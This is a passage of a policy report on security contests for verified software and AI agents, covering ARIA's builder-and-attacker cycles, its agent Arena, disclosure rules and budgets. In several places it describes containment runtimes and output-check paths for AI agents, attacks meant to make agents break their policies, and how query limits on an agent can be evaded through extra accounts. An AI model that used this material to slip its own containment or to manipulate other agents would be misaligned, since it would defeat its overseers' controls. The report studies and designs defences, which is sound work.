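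In the threat model, somebody who has not logged in can send any bytes at all to the server. The attacker wants to corrupt the server's memory, push it into a state the protocol forbids, or get in without permission. The specification has four main requirements:

1. The server either processes an input as the SSH standards prescribe or rejects it.
2. No malformed input corrupts memory.
3. The connection moves only between states in the order the standards allow.
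4. The server opens a session only after a valid login by an authorised user.

All four have to hold under any timing of events inside the server, including signals, which are interruptions from the operating system.

The fourth requirement can be proved with an invariant, like the one for the binary addition program. For every state s that the server can reach:

if a session is open in s, then the messages recorded in s include a valid login by some authorised user.

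The invariant holds at the start because no session is open. The builders then prove, for each kind of message and each timer event, that it cannot lead from a state where the invariant holds to one where it fails. This would have caught a flaw found in 2018 in libssh, a library for SSH. A client could send the "login succeeded" message that only a server should send, and libssh would treat the client as logged in. The proof would have failed at that message, because a session would have opened without a valid login on record.

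Signals matter because of flaws like regreSSHion, which ARIA cites. When a client took too long to log in, a timer signal interrupted the widely used OpenSSH server and ran code that was unsafe to run in the middle of other work. An attacker who timed the interruption correctly could take over the machine. A proof that covered only one message at a time would not have ruled out this flaw.

The proof covers the code that reads packets, the layer that sets up encryption, the login procedure and signal handling. It assumes that the cryptographic routines and the operating system's kernel are correct. A more ambitious version would add the code that runs several sessions over one connection, and the final goal is a complete server that administrators could install in place of their current one.

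Other SSH problems fall outside this claim. In the Terrapin attack of 2023, an attacker between the client and the server could delete messages from the start of an encrypted connection without either side noticing. The weakness was in the protocol, and the attacker was in a different position from the one in ARIA's threat model. In 2024 somebody hid a backdoor in xz, a compression library that some SSH servers loaded indirectly. That was a supply-chain attack, which ARIA excludes.

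A server that rejected every input would meet all four requirements in ARIA's sketch of the specification, because none requires it to let legitimate users in. ARIA would presumably catch this when judging practicality, but a contest should also test each entry with ordinary SSH clients.

A sensible team with a week to attack such a server would spend little time on the verified packet reader. It would instead check whether the machine uses the list of authorised users that the proof refers to, or what happens when the disk is full.

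### The proof checker and other targets

Another of ARIA's examples is the proof checker itself. The attacker, which may be an AI system, submits a crafted proof of a false statement. The builders must prove that the checker accepts only theorems that follow from the axioms of a precisely defined logic. The boundary encloses only the kernel, not the tools that search for proofs.

A proof checker may be the easiest target to judge, because a successful attack is a file that anyone can replay. Such an attack would also matter to the other teams, whose proofs depend on checkers. In May, ARIA called it an open problem to build a verified kernel that handles logics as rich as Lean's at practical speed. Lean's developers have since produced con-leche, which seems to meet much of that goal. Targets can go out of date within months, which supports ARIA's choice of short cycles.

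Two more examples concern AI systems directly. One is a runtime that limits an AI agent to the files, tools and connections it has explicit permission to use, even if an attacker already controls the agent. The other is an output path that sends every output of an AI system through a fixed series of checks. The proof for the output path would show that no output can skip a check, but not that the checks are effective, so an attacker who got a harmful message past a weak filter would not have disproved the claim.

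### The first eight projects

ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Its programme page doesn't name the teams or the attacking partner, and no results of the attacks appear to be public as of early December 2026. The first cycle was originally due to end in late October. More builders may join, since Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further application deadline on 31 October.

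ARIA had planned for three to six building teams and asked for attackers who could handle three to five at once. If all eight projects follow the same calendar, a single attacking team will have only one week to attack all eight systems. Starting the projects a week apart would give the attackers one system to attack each week, although they would have to prepare for the next one at the same time.

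### The Scaling Trust Arena

ARIA's other contest of this kind tests how well AI agents can deal with each other securely, and it does not require proof. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) set out provisional rules in March. In a challenge, several agents interact, each with a task to complete and security policies to respect, such as keeping certain data private.

Each agent would receive a utility score for how well it completes tasks and a security score for how well it keeps to its policies. ARIA wants to plot both on the same graph, because an agent that never interacts with anyone leaks nothing but is useless, while one that completes many tasks may have poor security. Secondary measures would cover cost and performance across different challenges.

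Attackers enter separately, have no task of their own, and succeed by making another agent violate its policies. ARIA also plans to enter a baseline agent and a baseline attacker, which would give a fixed point of comparison as the other entrants improve, provided ARIA left them unchanged. Anyone in the world may compete for a share of a multi-million-pound prize pool. The ranking would run continuously, with a snapshot each quarter, when ARIA could also add or retire challenges.

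If attackers earn money for each break, somebody could enter a weak agent under another name and break it. ARIA lists fake accounts on the leaderboard among the threats it expects its partner to handle. A simple defence would be to pay only for breaks of agents that rank highly on utility.

A security score based on past sessions is much weaker than a guarantee. An agent that leaks a secret in 1% of sessions could score 99%, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one leak, and the chance of at least one in 100 independent sessions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A more informative score would be the success rate of the best attacker the agent faced.

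ARIA funds work on proof elsewhere in the programme. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) gives a research track the task of turning empirical security into provable guarantees, and ARIA's *Funded projects* describes work in that track on models that learn to give checkable proofs with their answers. Tools from the programme will compete in the Arena, so some entrants may eventually come with proofs.

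A sponsor could add a separate class for agents with proved limits, but the policies would need careful wording. Suppose an agent that buys machine parts has to keep its maximum price secret, and the maximum is one of 128 whole-pound values. If the agent always answers whether it would pay a given price, a seller can halve the range with each question and find the maximum in seven questions. No agent could trade without revealing something, so a policy of complete secrecy would be impossible to satisfy. A gatekeeper could instead provably limit the agent to three answers per seller, which would leave 16 possible prices after three halvings. But a seller with three accounts would get nine answers, so the proof would also have to assume that each account belongs to a different seller.

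In March, ARIA planned to launch a digital Arena, then add challenges with simulations and world models, and later bring in trusted sensors and robots where they made the tests more realistic. The plan now seems more ambitious. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes a physical space in Britain where AI agents run small organisations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while others will earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses. The launch has moved from October 2026 to early 2027. ARIA has invited comments on an initial specification, so the rules may still change.

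Real machines and customers would make the Arena more realistic than a purely digital contest, but they would also make the utility score noisier, because an organisation can do badly through bad luck or a competitor's failure. A digital contest can repeat the same session thousands of times, whereas a small physical economy can provide only a few independent trials.

### Whether one week of attack is enough

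ARIA's builders have six times as long as its attackers, who also have to divide their attention. As a rough comparison, researchers in DARPA's hardware bounty needed about 1,300 hours for each valid vulnerability. At that rate, five people each working a 40-hour week would find 0.15 vulnerabilities on average and have about a 14% chance of finding at least one.

AI agents should make attackers much faster than they were in 2020. If the same five people were ten times as productive, their chance of finding a flaw would rise to about 79%. But if they had to cover eight systems in that week, it would fall to about 17% for each system. These numbers assume that flaws are as common as they were in DARPA's processors, and a well-verified system may have fewer. Even so, a week in which attackers find nothing is probably weak evidence of security when they have to cover many systems.

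Viewing access makes up for some of this, because it gives the attackers six weeks to prepare. It helps less if the builders rewrite their system in the last few days, so a contest should freeze the specification and the list of assumptions about two weeks before the attack. The sponsor could also run automated attacks throughout the building phase and save the human attackers for the specification and the assumptions.

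Moving to a new target after each cycle also means that a system from the first cycle may never face a second attack, even though attackers will have better tools a year later. A longer final round, in which attackers could return to any earlier system, would improve the format at little expense.

### Attackers of unequal skill

Builders' results aren't comparable if some face stronger attackers than others. ARIA partly avoids this problem by using the same attackers for everyone. However, an attack team that knows network protocols well but proof checkers poorly would still make a proof checker look safer than it is.

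A contest with several attacking teams could rotate them. With three builders and three attackers, each attacker would take a different system each week, so every builder would face every attacker within three weeks. The attackers' reports would have to stay sealed until the end, or the last attacker would benefit from the work of the first two.

The sponsor can also measure the attackers directly by planting known flaws in test copies. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a system has a real flaw, and the attackers report none. If they found six of ten planted flaws, and real ones are equally hard to find, the chance of a flaw falls to

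0.3 × 0.4 ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7), or about 15%.

If they found two of the ten, it falls only to about 26%. Chaudhuri and colleagues did something similar with two old bugs in Signal's code. In a contest, a bug in the verified code would be too easy to find, because the proof would fail. The sponsor should plant flaws in the unverified code, or weaken the specification so that the faulty program still passes.

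Evaluators in product certification schemes rate an attack's strength by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. Google's *Android Security* reports that pKVM, the software that isolates virtual machines on Android phones, reached Level 5 of one such scheme, SESIP. A contest could likewise publish what each attack required, including the attacks that failed.

Builders shouldn't be able to prepare for a particular test either. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a design where the company builds hardware for monitoring AI chips and a government-funded institute attacks it. The institute writes its own test plan, which Lucid does not review in advance. A protocol agreed before testing requires publishing even negative results. ARIA wants attack reports that can serve as a credible external record, but it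 doesn't seem to promise in its call that they will be public.

### Narrow claims that hold and broad claims that fail

Builders can avoid defeat by claiming very little. A team could prove only that its SSH packet reader never corrupts memory, and attackers might never refute that. Another team might try to verify the whole server and make one mistake. If the winner is the team whose claims survive attack, the first team wins with the less useful system, and later entrants learn to claim less.

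ARIA's main defence is that its staff have to approve each target. A contest needs a rule that works without such negotiations. The sponsor could publish a list of properties with points for each, and judge them separately:

| Property of the SSH server | Points | Narrow entry | Broad entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No input corrupts memory in the packet reader | 10 | Holds | Holds |
| Encryption starts as the standards require | 15 | Not claimed | Holds |
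| No session opens without a valid login | 35 | Not claimed | Holds |
| Sessions on one connection stay separate | 40 | Not claimed | Broken |

The narrow entry gets 10 points and the broad one gets 60. An all-or-nothing rule would have given the broad entry zero, even though that entry established everything the narrow one did and two more important properties.

A broken claim has to carry a penalty, or teams would claim every property on the list. If the penalty equals the points the claim would have earned, the broad entry drops to 20 points and still wins. But a team would then gain on average from any claim with a better than even chance of surviving, which is far too low a standard for a guarantee. A penalty of nine times the points would make a claim worthwhile only if its chance of surviving were above 90%, but the broad entry would lose 360 points for one failure, so most teams would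 go back to narrow claims.

A better rule would let builders state how confident they are. For a property worth v points and a stated confidence q between 0 and 1, the score could be

v(2q − q²) if the claim survives, and −vq² if attackers break it.

If the true chance of survival is r, the average score is v(2rq − q²), which is highest when q = r. Builders therefore do best on average by stating their true confidence, and adding a claim at that confidence never lowers their average score. If the broad team had been certain of its first three properties but only 50% confident in the fourth, it would have lost 10 points for the failure and finished with 50. The sponsor could reserve the word "guarantee" for claims with a stated confidence of at least 95%.

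Scoring builders' stated confidence by whether their claims survive attack rewards them for predicting survival, which is easier to achieve than being right. If attackers find only half of all flaws, a claim with a 40% chance of being wrong survives 80% of the time, so an honest builder would state 80% even though the claim has only a 60% chance of being right. Planting known flaws would help the sponsor estimate how many flaws attackers miss and correct for this.

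The properties also depend on each other. An attacker who can overwrite the server's memory may be able to open a session without logging in, so breaking the first property could also break the third. The published list has to state these dependencies, and breaking a property should cancel the points for everything that relied on it.

Builders can also narrow a claim through its assumptions. "No input corrupts memory" means almost nothing if the proof assumes every packet is well formed. The sponsor should fix the permitted assumptions in advance, as ARIA does for the cryptographic routines and the kernel in its SSH example, and deduct points for any others. As in a bounty, it should also pay attackers who cause serious harm without violating the claim. The builder would keep the points for what it proved, and future entrants and users would learn from the attacker's report what the claim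 had left out.

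## Dual-use risks and rules for disclosure

An attack report that helps builders repair a system can also help someone break into it. Failed proofs, realistic simulators and the AI tools that entrants develop can be misused too, so a sponsor has to decide before the contest who will have access to each of these and when.

### What each format could give away

| Format | What someone with harmful aims could gain | How directly it would help them |
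|---|---|---|
| Sets of specified programs | AI that reasons better about code | Indirectly, because nobody depends on the programs |
| One deployed system | Hints about where the code may be faulty | Directly, if the fault is in the version people run |
| Simulated physical systems | A description of a real grid or plant | Directly, if the model is accurate |
| Bounties | Working attacks, collected in one place | Directly, until users install a repair |
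| Builders and attackers | Attacks on new systems, and better attack tools | Very little until people use the systems or turn the tools on others |

Most failed proofs have harmless explanations, such as a weak prover or a missing lemma. But when a proof keeps failing at the same point, the code may be wrong there. Signal Shot's public tracker already shows which functions still lack proofs. If it also showed where each attempt had failed, attackers would have fewer places to search. A reasonable compromise is to publish what contributors have proved and ask them to report suspected faults in the code privately.

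In a simulated system, realism and secrecy conflict. An accurate model of a power grid makes a better test, but it also shows which parts of the grid would cause the most disruption if they failed. Even a certificate can be sensitive, because it shows how close a plant normally runs to its safety limits.

A sponsor that pays for attacks collects an archive of them that is worth stealing. ARIA lists the theft of other participants' strategies or code among the threats it expects in its Arena.

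Verification may still favour defenders in the long run. Today they have to secure every entry point, while an attacker needs only one. ARIA argues that this imbalance comes from how people currently build software, and that proofs could remove whole classes of flaws at once. That is plausible for code that the proofs cover. However, defenders benefit only after they install the verified software, whereas attackers can use better AI immediately.

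### Whether prizes speed up AI capabilities

A contest could also do harm by making AI more capable in general. In a forum discussion of the AI for Math Fund, which supports AI tools for mathematics, one commenter argued that such prizes draw mathematically minded people into capabilities work. They considered guaranteed-safe AI too speculative to make up for that, and expected the money to attract mostly people who want to advance AI as fast as possible.

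The defender replied that engineers already use closely related methods, so the work has practical benefits in the near term. Other plans for controlling superhuman AI seemed even more speculative to the defender, such as persuading everyone to stop developing it forever or relying on AI systems to supervise each other. The critic then narrowed the objection, arguing that it would be better to develop safety guarantees that could use new AI capabilities that were going to arrive anyway. The defender answered that this was exactly the aim, but that it required some real advances in AI first.

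Those advances have now happened without any prize for guaranteed safety. AI companies have built provers that can handle famous open problems, and a few million dollars from a sponsor would probably add little. This weakens both the objection and the case for funding better provers. A sponsor can now fund the work the critic preferred, such as specifications, world models and ways to check them.

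The concern about talent is harder to dismiss, because a mathematician who spends a year on a contest can't spend it on other safety research. This concern applies most to contests that supply a set of programs with their specifications, where nearly all the effort goes into proving. Those sets also make good training material for models, since a proof checker can generate the reward signal automatically.

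### The lattice-cryptography release

Lattice cryptography hides secrets in high-dimensional grids of points and is a leading way to protect data from future quantum computers. In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some structured lattices that an unreleased model had found. Two weeks earlier, it had privately shown the results to several outside cryptographers who belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes as a newly formed panel of 21 experts.

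CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared on the day of the release. Call the size of each structured block n and the number of blocks k. For a fixed k, the attack's running time grows roughly as

n^(c log n) for some constant c,

which is much slower than exponential growth. But the attack is still hopelessly expensive at the sizes people use. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two US standards the panel examined. Those standards also keep n at 256 and gain security by increasing k, whereas the attack's advantage appears as n grows.

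Publication therefore gave attackers nothing they could use now, and it warned designers that structured lattices may be weaker than they thought. The panel expects the attack to improve. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, and building systems in which a broken scheme is easy to replace.

However, the private review had drawbacks. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes two weeks of rumours, including false claims that the widely used RSA system had been broken. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) explains how the paper's title got out. Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the title, a short fingerprint that can later be used to prove that someone knew a text. A hash can't be turned back into the text,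 but anyone can check whether a guess produces the same hash. An outsider found the title by having AI models generate plausible ones to check.

Aaronson did not understand why Anthropic hadn't released the paper once the rumours began, since there was no imminent threat. That criticism has some merit, but the delay also gave the panel time to estimate the resources the attack would need, so the public got a credible assessment along with the news.

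A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. Publication would be much riskier in this case. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat, but they are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

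Withholding details is easier to justify here, because people depend on the affected systems and can't replace them overnight. But outsiders then can't judge how serious the weaknesses are or when secrecy stops being useful, and other laboratories may find the same weaknesses. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure but warns against slowing the research, because confidence in cryptographic systems comes from their surviving open attack. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though the argument is standard among cryptographers.

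A contest could follow both examples by publishing, after a short review, attacks that are far from practical and withholding those that threaten systems in use, provided that an outside panel can examine the withheld attacks and report its conclusions. The panel that reviewed the lattice results also asked AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Sponsors should publish the same information, since it helps people judge a guarantee and is usually of little use to attackers.

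### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to find flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by early November Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers.

Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives a higher figure of 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that this figure includes every released patch, whether or not the maintainers had replied to the report. The share of reported flaws with a fix is about 4% by the lower count and 12% by the higher one.

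The harshest criticism comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. It counts 11,813 new findings but only 15 new fixes between early September and early November. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because most of the findings are unreviewed candidates. VulnCheck also treats a rise in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own.

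Even so, maintainers have too many reports to read. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to them, without the independent check that outside security firms gave the rest. The maintainer of curl judged that 19 of a batch of 34 reports were not vulnerabilities and that six were real but minor. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public.

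A contest could overwhelm a program's maintainers, because its deadline produces many reports at once. Suppose it ends with 100 valid reports about one program, and the maintainers can fix ten a week. They would have fixed about 43 after 30 days. If the rules made every report public then, attackers could learn of roughly 57 unrepaired flaws. A sponsor should agree with the maintainers beforehand on how many reports they can handle, and stop accepting attacks on a program when its queue reaches that limit.

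Asking entrants to supply repairs would help only if the repairs were good. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two mid-2026 models on six complex flaws and found that few patches closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Newer models may do better. In a contest about guarantees, the entrant could also submit a proof that the repaired program meets the specification, though the proof would not help with a flaw that the specification does not cover.

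### Private reporting with a deadline

Under private reporting, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers first and the public after a fixed period. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens that period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, or to 7 if attackers are already using the flaw. The new limits apply to flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027, and maintainers who are making progress can get a two-week extension.

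Shorter disclosure deadlines make sense if other people's AI tools are likely to find the same flaw. If outsiders have a 1% chance of finding it each day, the chance that they have found it is about 26% after 30 days and 60% after 90. The chance may be much higher in a contest, because many entrants search the same system with similar models. But shorter deadlines mean that more flaws become public before they are repaired, so they work only if the number of reports is limited.

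Anthropic notes that much real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices, so it usually waits another 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

While a report of a flaw is private, users may rely on a guarantee that the sponsor knows is broken. The sponsor should immediately mark the guarantee as disputed, without saying why. Attackers will learn from this that a flaw exists, but letting people trust a false claim seems worse.

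Hashes can restore some of the lost trust. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding before it reveals the details, so outsiders can later confirm that nobody rewrote it. A matching hash shows that the finding existed when the hash was published, but not that it existed earlier or that it is correct. Anthropic's entries contain long technical descriptions, which are much harder to guess than a paper's title. A sponsor that hashes short texts should first add a long random number to each one, so that nobody can identify the text by hashing guesses.

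### Delayed release of tools

A sponsor can let entrants keep a powerful prover or attack agent private for some months. When the result is a proof, this barely reduces trust in it, because outsiders can still check it. This approach fits well with ARIA's rule that its cybersecurity teams publish their specifications and proofs but keep ownership of their tools.

Delaying the release of an attack agent reduces trust much more when the agent finds nothing. Outsiders who can't run the agent can't tell whether the system is strong or the agent is weak. One remedy is to have an independent team test the agent on planted flaws and publish the share it finds. Delay also hurts smaller teams, which can't build on unreleased tools.

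### Synthetic targets

A contest can use an invented power grid instead of a real one, or a weakened version of a security system. Cryptographers often work with weakened versions. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced a new attack on a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. The attack didn't threaten any system in use, but it gave information about the cipher's safety margin.

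Anyone can inspect a synthetic target, so it costs nothing in openness. But a guarantee for an invented grid doesn't carry over to a real one, unless the entrant proves a more general theorem. For a water tank with capacity H, maximum demand D and maximum inflow P, the gatekeeper would permit an inflow u at level x only if

D − x ≤ u ≤ H − x.

A permitted inflow exists at every level from 0 to H exactly when D ≤ P and D ≤ H. An entrant could prove this for all values and test the software with made-up numbers. A water company could then check the two conditions against its own figures without disclosing those figures. A real grid would have many more conditions, and the operator would still have to confirm that the model's equations fit its equipment.

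### Vetted entrants and managed access

ARIA checks the identity of applicants for its cybersecurity grants and reviews any national-security risk before it reads their proposals in full. But it plans to let anyone in the world compete in the Arena. AI companies also restrict their most capable tools. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes three levels of access to Anthropic's models for security work.

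Vetting participants reduces the number of independent attackers, so a guarantee that nobody breaks is less convincing. It may also exclude capable people because of their nationality or because they have no institution to vouch for them. Vetting seems justified for access to hazardous material or unpatched attacks, but not for writing proofs about public code.

With managed access, hazardous data stays on the sponsor's computers. Entrants submit software and receive only a score. This lets more people compete, but they can't check the data for mistakes. Researchers found the faulty specifications in CLEVER through public scrutiny. Independent reviewers with full access could audit the data and publish the number of errors they find. The sponsor also has to limit how often each entrant can submit, because every score reveals a little about the data.

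### An oversight committee

In March, ARIA planned a Safety Oversight Committee for the Arena to give independent opinions on disclosure, rule changes, and challenges that might lead AI agents to develop harmful abilities. ARIA would remain responsible for choosing the challenges, and its plan did not mention giving the committee power to stop one.

Such a committee could handle cases that fixed rules don't anticipate, like an attack that also works on systems outside the contest. It would add little trust if its advice stayed private and the sponsor could ignore it. A stronger committee could delay any publication for up to 30 days, but would have to publish its reasons afterwards. Members' pay should not depend on the contest's success. ARIA wants all results and transcripts to become public "at some point", and the committee would be a sensible body to set the date.

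### Whether biology should be a challenge domain

The question of dual-use risk may come up soon. ARIA lists self-driving laboratories and autonomous biological systems among the AI systems its Scaling Trust tools should eventually serve. Anthropic calls AI fundamentally dual-use and considers it critical to evaluate biological risks.

Biology is a poor fit for an open contest. If a builder claims that a DNA synthesiser cannot make a certain pathogen, a successful attack is a way to make that pathogen. The judge could not safely replay the attack, and patching the synthesiser later would not make the attack safe to publish. The specification could also be hazardous. Reporting attacks privately and publishing them after a deadline works fairly well for software, but in biology it would only postpone the harm.

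Some of the machinery around biology is more suitable. Entrants could prove the following about the software that controls a synthesiser:

for every list L of forbidden sequences and every order s, the machine makes s only if the screening program approves s when given L.

The theorem holds for any list, so a public contest could use a list of harmless sequences. As with ARIA's verified output path, the proof would not show that the screening is good enough, so vetted specialists would have to judge the real list and the screening program in private. Public contests could also cover a laboratory's simpler equipment, but they should exclude tasks that require entrants to predict or design what a biological agent does.

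## What sponsors can afford and what the money buys

A contest has to pay for independent reviewers, secure computers and an oversight committee as well as prizes. The budgets of similar programmes at ARIA and DARPA are the best guides to the total cost.

### What similar programmes cost

ARIA set aside £20 million for its cybersecurity call. It expected to pay about £2.5–3.5 million to each of three to six building teams and £2–3 million to the attackers. Four building teams at £3 million each and attackers at £2.5 million would cost £14.5 million, leaving £5.5 million for later applicants and for teams that need extra help deploying their systems. ARIA now lists eight projects. Even at £2.5 million each, they would use the whole £20 million and leave nothing for the attackers, so either some awards are smaller than planned or the budget has grown.

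ARIA also expects each team to budget up to £200,000 per eight-week cycle for computing. Seven cycles would take £1.4 million of a £3 million award. The remaining £1.6 million would pay three people for 15 months at about £430,000 per person per year, including overheads. That should attract good engineers, though AI companies can probably pay the best ones more.

ARIA has earmarked about £10 million to build and run its Arena platform over three years. It tentatively plans to award £250,000 a quarter, split among the active challenges, and a £1 million grand prize each season. If a season lasts a year, the prizes would total £2 million a year, or £6 million over three years, which is less than the platform would cost.

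DARPA's first cyber contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, put an even smaller share of its spending into prizes. Reuters' *Geeks Win Millions for Teaching Computers to Battle Each Other* reports that the agency spent $55 million on the contest. The top three teams won $2 million, $1 million and $750,000, together about 7% of the total. Some of the rest went to teams as seed funding, and the final used seven supercomputers on a stage in Las Vegas.

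The later AI Cyber Challenge put far more into prizes. DARPA's *AIxCC* page gives a total of $29.5 million, including $7 million for small businesses in the initial phase. The seven semifinal winners received $2 million each, and the top three finalists shared another $8.5 million. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes organising the contest as two years of work with more than 100 organisations, but DARPA does not appear to have published the cost of that work. The contest produced seven complete systems, all due for release as open source, at about $4.2 million in prizes per system. That is close to what ARIA planned to pay each building team in grants.

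Computing was a small part of the cost. Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits for the final, or $945,000 across all seven. Slides that Carney presented in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* show that the teams spent only $359,000 of this, including $82,000 on models. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that, during development, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also each donated $350,000 in model credits, and Microsoft gave cloud credits for the semifinal. The three donations of model credits total $1.05 million, less than 4% of the prize money.

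DARPA also gives an average cost of $152 per successful task and compares it with bug bounties that can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison understates the cost per task, because the $152 covers only the computing in the final and leaves out the prizes and two years of development.

### When a prize is cheaper than a grant

Suppose ten equally matched teams each spend £1 million of their own money on a contest. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, so the teams break even on average only if the prizes total £10 million. Grants totalling £10 million would pay for the same amount of work.

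Prizes can still save money if entrants get something else out of the contest, such as publicity or a tool they can sell. But they become harder to fund if the task may be impossible. Let n be the number of teams, c the cost to each, v the value of these other benefits to each team, and s the chance that any team meets the standard for winning. Entrants break even on average if the total prize P satisfies

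sP = n(c − v).

| Case | s | v | Prize needed for ten teams that spend £1m each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to succeed, no other benefits | 100% | £0 | £10m |
| Certain to succeed, useful by-products | 100% | £600,000 | £4m |
| Long shot, no other benefits | 30% | £0 | £33m |

In the last case the sponsor would still pay only £10 million on average, because most of the time nobody would win. But it would have to keep £33 million available, perhaps for years. A prize therefore works best for a task that somebody will probably complete and that entrants have other reasons to attempt. Verifying a popular cryptographic library fits much better than proving the safety of a new kind of AI system.

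Even a fair bet can be too risky for a small team. In the first case, each entrant has a 90% chance of losing £1 million, which a university group or a new company may be unable to afford. The winners could then be the organisations with the most money. Ten teams may also duplicate each other's work, whereas a grant-maker can give each team a different target.

Grants have the opposite weakness, since the sponsor has to guess in advance who will do well. A cautious grant-maker might have missed the team that came fourth in the AI Cyber Challenge, which was among the smallest and, according to Zhang and colleagues, had AI write more than 90% of its code. If AI cuts the cost of a serious entry from £1 million to £100,000, the break-even prize for ten teams falls to £1 million. Cheaper entries will probably make prizes more attractive to sponsors, at least for tasks where computing isn't the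 main expense.

### Paying in stages

A sponsor can combine the two methods. Suppose ten teams each spend £250,000 on a first stage, and the best four each spend another £1 million on a final, for a total of £6.5 million. The sponsor could contribute £200,000 to each first-stage entry and £750,000 to each final entry, which comes to £5 million, and offer a prize of £1.5 million. Entrants would still break even on average, and the sponsor would still pay £6.5 million in total. But no team could lose more than £300,000, compared with £1.25 million if the sponsor paid only the winner.

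Both DARPA contests used some version of this. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, most competitors funded themselves, but DARPA (2014) also gave seed funding to a group of invited teams. Those teams included ForAllSecure, which won, and GrammaTech, whose joint team with the University of Virginia came second. The third-placed team, from the University of California, had no seed funding. This suggests that an open track and a funded track can work side by side, though it is only one contest and DARPA presumably invited teams that were already strong.

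In the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA had committed $21 million of the $29.5 million, or 71%, before the final. The rest depended on small differences in score. Trail of Bits came second with 219 points and won $3 million, while Theori came third with 211 and won $1.5 million. The scoring rules deducted points for inaccurate submissions, and without that penalty Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits 227 to 220. Such a penalty is reasonable, but it shouldn't change a team's prize by $1.5 million. Paying a fixed amount for each property proved, as in the ladder of milestones for a deployed system, would avoid these jumps in prize money.

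For a guaranteed-safety challenge, grants seem best for work that nobody can score mechanically, such as writing specifications and building simulators. Prizes suit work that judges can score by running a proof checker or replaying an attack. Attackers need both grants and prizes, because a prize alone pays them nothing for a careful attack that fails.

### Whether prizes attract more work than they pay for

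The usual evidence that prizes attract more spending than they pay out is the Ansari X Prize, a $10 million award for private spaceflight won in 2004. By the organiser's count, 26 teams together spent more than $100 million competing for it, which would be more than ten times the prize. But some backers might have spent the money on rockets anyway, and the organiser benefits from a high figure.

The cyber contests also drew many teams, over 100 at the start of the Cyber Grand Challenge according to DARPA and more than 90 for the AI Cyber Challenge according to The Record. These numbers show a lot of interest, but a team that quits after a week counts as much as one that works for two years. Neither contest appears to have published what its entrants spent, so nobody can calculate how much work each dollar of prize money attracted.

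Some researchers also prefer prizes because AI changes so quickly. Kim, who led the winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that traditional university funding "doesn't work very well" in such a fast-changing field (*Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*). A winner's opinion is weak evidence about prizes in general, but grants do often commit a team to a plan that AI progress can make obsolete within months.

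Zhang and colleagues tested a few basic methods on the 63 flaws planted in the final, and each method alone solved about half of its tasks. A system that had applied these methods reliably would have come in the top three. Two teams' systems stopped working about halfway through the final and still finished second and third. Much of DARPA's prize money therefore rewarded reliable engineering. The contest also produced advances, since six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the basic bug-finding method missed.

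A prize can also pay for work that would have happened without it, such as DeepMind's proofs about Signal's code. Before setting a large reward, a sponsor should ask the leading AI companies whether they already plan to do the work.

### What £1 million, £10 million and £50 million would buy

The estimates below assume that a specialist costs £1,000 a day, or about £200,000 a year including overheads, and that the teams that build and the attackers cost what ARIA planned to pay them. Many of the amounts could easily be wrong by half.

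| Format | £1 million | £10 million | £50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of specified programs | One round of 50 repositories | Five yearly rounds of 100 larger repositories | More than the format needs |
| One deployed system | One library | One large product, or three or four smaller programs | About 15 programs |
| Gatekeepers in simulators | A tank and a small grid, in software only | Several independent simulators and a hardware final | Trials at working sites |
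| Bounties | One guarantee | Ten guarantees | More than the format needs |
| Builders and attackers | Two building teams for one cycle | Two building teams for seven cycles | Twelve building teams and three attacking teams |

At £10 million, the money might divide like this, in millions of pounds:

| Format | Preparing targets | Awards and prizes | Attackers | Judging | Upkeep |
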